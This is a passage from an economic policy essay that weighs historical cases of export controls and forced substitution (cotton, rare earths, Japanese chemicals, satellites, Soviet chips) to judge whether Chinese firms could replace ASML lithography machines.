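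ASML's machines compete with a Chinese toolmaker's products, as British yarn competed with French yarn, while foreign lenses and lasers are equipment the toolmaker needs, as British machinery was for French spinners. The French case suggests that a control on parts may not stop an industry that has suddenly gained a protected market. But the French needed simpler equipment. A workshop could build an early spinning jenny, which cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages. Juhász also points out that most of what France needed was already in place.

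She also warned against using her results to argue for protecting young industries today. Multinational companies now move technology and people between countries much more easily, according to the American Economic Association (2017). Her warning applies less to Chinese lithography than to most industries, because export controls are meant to stop technology and people from moving.

### Doing without American cotton and Chinese rare earths

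The American Civil War cut off Britain's supply of cotton from the South in 1861. The United States had provided 77 per cent of Britain's raw cotton and India 17 per cent. British textile output fell by as much as half. Mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and harder to prepare for spinning.

Hanlon counted patents for machines that removed seeds, loosened fibres and cleaned them, the three types that mattered most for Indian cotton. These patents rose sharply compared with those for other spinning technologies and peaked three years into the war. In four years, Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker, went through four designs for its seed-removing machines. Mills wasted 19–30 per cent less Indian cotton in 1868 than in 1862.

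The inventions also changed prices. The price of Indian cotton first fell relative to that of American cotton, then recovered from late 1862 as the new machines arrived. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton prices did not recover in the same way. Both cottons came in quantities too small to justify new machines, which supports the idea that inventors respond to market size.

However, Britain had the best textile engineers in the world, and they were adapting familiar machines to a poorer material. SMIC did something similar when it used old immersion machines to make 7-nanometre chips, but building a lithography machine from scratch is a different kind of task.

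A more recent shortage led companies to use less of a material without finding a new supplier. In July 2010 China cut its export quota for rare earths by 72 per cent for the rest of the year. Prices rose by 10 to 45 times, and China lifted the quotas only in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) compared industries in the world's 50 largest economies that depended heavily on rare earths with those that did not.

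Outside China, industries that depended more on rare earths filed more patents for using them efficiently or replacing them. They filed 7.4 per cent more for each standard deviation of dependence, a measure of how widely industries vary. Their exports also grew faster, by 0.35 percentage points a year. Chinese industries, which still had plentiful supplies, showed no clear increase in either. Alfaro and colleagues used an AI model to sort the patents, so some are probably in the wrong category. Growing demand for electric cars and wind turbines may also explain part of the rise, although the researchers tried to allow for it.

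New mines and processing plants did much less. The main American mine reopened, went bankrupt and started again only in 2018. Most processing stayed in China, and the surge in patents faded once Chinese exports resumed. When China restricted rare earths again in 2025, European car-parts makers still depended on Chinese magnets. This episode supports ASML's case for continuing to sell, because the return of cheap supplies removed much of the reason to replace them. But it shows that fifteen years' warning may not be enough if nobody pays for an alternative.

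### Chinese companies under American controls

The study closest to the present dispute, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examines a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. American officials first planned to cover 77 types of product but dropped 18 after a review. The study compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the 18 dropped types.

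The first group's imports of restricted goods fell by about 90 per cent from the United States and by 55 per cent from the world as a whole. Over the period to 2013, its research spending rose by 49 per cent and its patent applications by 41 per cent, relative to the second group's. Its sales fell by 3.4 per cent, so the companies had not fully replaced what they lost.

Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods responded even more strongly, filing 361 per cent more patent applications related to those goods. The percentage is so large because they had filed very few before. The increase was 0.07 applications per company a year, which implies a rise from about one application a year for every 50 companies to one for every 11.

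Chinese tax records show who supplied whom only from 2014, so Liu and colleagues had to assume the same links existed in earlier years. A company may have been supplying the restricted goods in 2014 because it had already learned to make them, which would exaggerate the effect. When they compare more closely matched companies, the result for patents is still statistically significant, but the result for importers' research spending is not. Patents also don't show whether the Chinese goods ever became as good as the American ones.

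Research on the Entity List, which targets named companies rather than types of goods, gives less support to Fouquet's warning. Hayakawa and Yang's *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (2025) found that Chinese companies on the list did not raise their research spending between 2015 and 2022, in total or relative to their size. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that listing reduced companies' revenue, employment and assets. Han, Jiang and Mei looked at whole sectors and found that Chinese companies filed more patents where Chinese and American technology had grown further apart, but were less profitable and less productive.

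These results are consistent if a ban hurts the company that loses its supplies and helps Chinese companies that can supply replacements. YMTC suffered when Lam could no longer service its machines, while Naura gained a market for spare parts. A study of listed companies like YMTC would miss most of the benefit to Naura. The evidence on Chinese suppliers is therefore more relevant to Fouquet's warning, but it is weaker.

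American sellers lost money as well. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, followed companies whose Chinese customers went on US control lists. Within about 20 trading days, the suppliers' shares fell by 2.5 per cent more than expected, a loss of $857 million for the average company and $130 billion for all 156. Their revenue later fell by 8.6 per cent and their workforce by 6.6 per cent compared with similar exporters. After three years, they had not found enough new customers to replace those they had lost.

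Their investment did not fall noticeably, so the lost sales may have done little harm to their technology. Similarly, CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries and found no substantial evidence that the controls had reduced innovation.

Crosignani and colleagues found that the targeted Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and kept about the same number of suppliers. Their data don't measure quality, so a maker of inferior parts counts as much as the American company it replaced. Suppliers in other countries also sold more, and the study gives ASML as an example. The MATCH Act is meant to stop Chinese buyers from turning to suppliers in allied countries.

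### Chips for Chinese supercomputers

In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List, saying it believed their computers were being used in nuclear weapons work. Intel could no longer supply chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world. Sixteen months later another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place. It was almost three times as fast and used about 41,000 processors designed in China.

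The timing of TaihuLight's development doesn't support the common claim that the ban backfired. Its designers had been working on the same family of processors for about a decade, and an earlier Sunway computer had already used Chinese chips in 2011. At most, the ban encouraged the government to finish what it had started. TaihuLight was also weaker than its ranking suggested, since it was slower than Tianhe-2 on a test that depends more on moving data in and out of memory.

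The upgrade of Tianhe-2 is a better test. China's National University of Defense Technology designed a chip to replace the Intel accelerators, which did most of the computer's calculations. The upgraded machine appeared in the world rankings in 2018, about three years after the ban. Each new chip was more than twice as fast as the one it replaced, though by then Intel had a somewhat faster accelerator. The computer still used Intel's ordinary processors alongside the new Chinese chips.

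The engineers had a sympathetic customer in the state, which wanted the computer and needed only tens of thousands of chips, whatever they cost. They also had to replace only the chip's design, because a foreign factory could still make the chip. TSMC made processors for Phytium, a Chinese chip company with ties to the same university, until Washington put Phytium on the Entity List in 2021. A Chinese lithography company can't send its design to a foreign factory in the same way, because the hardest part is making the lens and the laser.

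### Japanese chemicals and South Korean fabs

In July 2019 Japan tightened its export rules for three materials that South Korea needed for chips and displays. It cited security, but the two countries were also in a dispute over Korean court rulings on forced labour under Japanese rule. Japanese companies needed a separate licence for each shipment, and approval could take 90 days. Japan began to grant licences within weeks, and neither Samsung nor SK Hynix had to stop production.

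Japan's export rules never really became a ban, but they still led South Korea to replace much of the hydrogen fluoride it bought from Japanese producers. Fabs use the chemical to etch and clean wafers. By early 2020, the Korean company Soulbrain had expanded its output of a very pure liquid version. By the end of that year, Korean imports of the chemical from Japan were more than 80 per cent below their 2018 level, and they stayed low even after Japan relaxed the rules in 2023.

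Resist for EUV machines was harder to replace. Samsung at first bought some from a Japanese-owned plant in Belgium. Resist from the Korean company Dongjin Semichem passed Samsung's tests at the end of 2021, about two and a half years after the curbs began, but only for limited use. Japan still supplied about three-quarters of South Korea's resist imports in 2022.

This is probably the best example of the process Fouquet describes. Samsung and SK Hynix had seen little reason to risk production on untested local chemicals until the threat of a shortage persuaded them to let Korean suppliers into their fabs. They could do so quickly because a fab can try a new chemical on a few wafers, and Korean companies already knew how to make cruder versions. Some of these companies bought their raw hydrogen fluoride from China.

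The case suggests that a licence rule may not do less harm than a ban. Korean companies kept receiving Japanese materials but still switched suppliers, because they no longer trusted Japan to keep approving the shipments. Chinese fabs may react the same way if ASML needs American permission to service their machines.

### Satellites without American parts

From March 1999 the United States treated commercial satellites and their parts as weapons for export purposes. Congress had ordered the change after American satellite companies were accused of helping China improve its rockets. Any country buying an American satellite, or a European one with American parts, now faced slow and unpredictable licensing, and sales to China stopped.

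European companies gained first. France's Alcatel built the communications satellite Apstar 6 without controlled American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched it in 2005. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, sold several more. They worked well enough to compete with American satellites because Europe's experienced industry had to replace only certain components. But Thales Alenia dropped the product line in 2013 after it emerged that an American supplier had wrongly described some parts as uncontrolled.

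China took longer to build a comparable satellite of its own. It launched the first satellite of a new, larger type in 2006, but the solar panels failed to open. The next, built for Nigeria, lost power in 2008 after about 18 months in orbit. Later ones were more reliable, and China sold them to countries such as Venezuela, Pakistan and Bolivia, often with a loan. The home market was small but secure because state companies ran most of China's satellites.

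US companies said in a government survey that the rules had cost them about $600 million a year in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. They also lost market share, though partly because the telecoms boom collapsed in 2001. Congress let the president relax the rules for most countries from 2013 but kept the ban on sales to China.

The American rules gave European companies a reason to remove American parts, and the MATCH Act would do the same. ASML would find this much harder than Alcatel did, because its light sources come from San Diego. But smaller European and Japanese suppliers of chipmaking equipment could decide that removing American components is worth the effort. The House bill tries to prevent this by also claiming jurisdiction over goods that contain almost any modern chip.

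### Soviet copies of American chips

The Soviet Union was under a Western embargo on advanced electronics for its last four decades. The United States and its allies agreed on the restrictions through CoCom, a committee in Paris. In 1962 Soviet leaders decided to devote Zelenograd, a new town near Moscow, to microelectronics. Later that decade, the minister in charge told engineers to copy an American chip exactly.

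Soviet spies supplied designs, samples and machines, and Soviet factories made working copies, including a version of Intel's 8080 processor a few years after the original came out in 1974. The Soviet Union also had its own maker of lithography equipment, Planar in Minsk. By most estimates, the Soviet chip industry was still about five years behind in the 1980s, and further behind in quality and volume.

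A copier can fall further behind in absolute terms even if the delay stays the same. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a chip that is five years behind has fewer transistors by a factor of:

2^(5/2) ≈ 5.7

By the time Soviet engineers worked out how to make an American chip, American companies were selling a better one. A stolen design also didn't include the experience of the people who ran the factory. Soviet fabs had trouble getting clean enough chemicals and keeping yields up, and the embargo made it harder to buy equipment that would have helped.

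The embargo was only part of the problem. The armed forces were the main customer for good chips, and the country had no computer or consumer electronics industry comparable to those of the United States and Japan. Factories had production targets to meet and little to gain from pleasing customers. Reformers could have changed some of this without Western help, so it is hard to say how much of the gap the embargo caused.

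### Which conditions hold for Chinese lithography

| Product | Difficulty | Home market | Time to a substitute | Did it match the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer accelerators in China | Hard to design | Tiny, but the state paid | About 3 years | Better than the chips it replaced, slower than Intel's newest |
| Hydrogen fluoride in South Korea | Moderate | Very large | Less than a year | Yes, for many uses |
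| EUV resist in South Korea | High | Large | About 2½ years | Only for limited use |
| Communications satellites | High | Modest in China | About 6 years in Europe, 8–10 in China | Yes in Europe; China's first two failed |
| Soviet chips | Very high, and constantly rising | Small outside the armed forces | A few years for each copy | No |
| Immersion machines in China | Very high, but rising slowly | Large | Most forecasts fall between 2028 and 2038 | Not yet |

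China's home market is big enough to justify the cost of developing a lithography machine unless the odds of success are very poor. The state has put about $1 billion into Aishengna. If the company earned $15 million on each machine and were certain to succeed, it would need to sell 67 machines to recover that money, or about a year and a half of China's past imports. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the project would be worthwhile only if the company could sell 667 machines when it succeeded, or almost fifteen years of imports. The real cost is higher because China also has to pay for new suppliers of optics, lasers and resist.

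China is also trying to match immersion machines whose basic specifications have barely changed, while the Soviet Union had to catch up with technology that kept advancing. Immersion machines have used the same wavelength and maximum numerical aperture since about 2007. ASML has improved their speed and overlay since then, but a Chinese machine as good as a ten-year-old ASML model would still be useful for most of the chips China makes. EUV is closer to the Soviet case, because ASML keeps making its EUV machines more powerful and precise.

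Chinese toolmakers can now test their machines in real fabs, as Korean chemical companies did with their products after 2019. But lithography will take far longer than the chemicals did. A fab can try a new chemical on a few wafers within weeks, while a new lithography machine takes months to install and adjust, and any fault may have dozens of causes.

China's main obstacle is skills. French spinners could hire British mechanics who knew the whole process, and Korean companies already made less pure versions of the chemicals they needed. China has hired former ASML engineers, but no single engineer knows how to make the whole machine, and ZEISS's knowledge of lenses is spread across many specialists. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls have made China's push for self-sufficiency more urgent and better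 coordinated. Urgency and coordination help most with money and customers, which China already has.

The length of a ban also affects whether buyers keep developing substitutes. Work on replacing rare earths faded when Chinese exports resumed after five years, and the House version of the MATCH Act would also expire after five. If Chinese companies believed that ASML would return in 2032, they would have less reason to invest in a rival that might not be ready until then, but few are likely to believe it after so many rounds of new controls.
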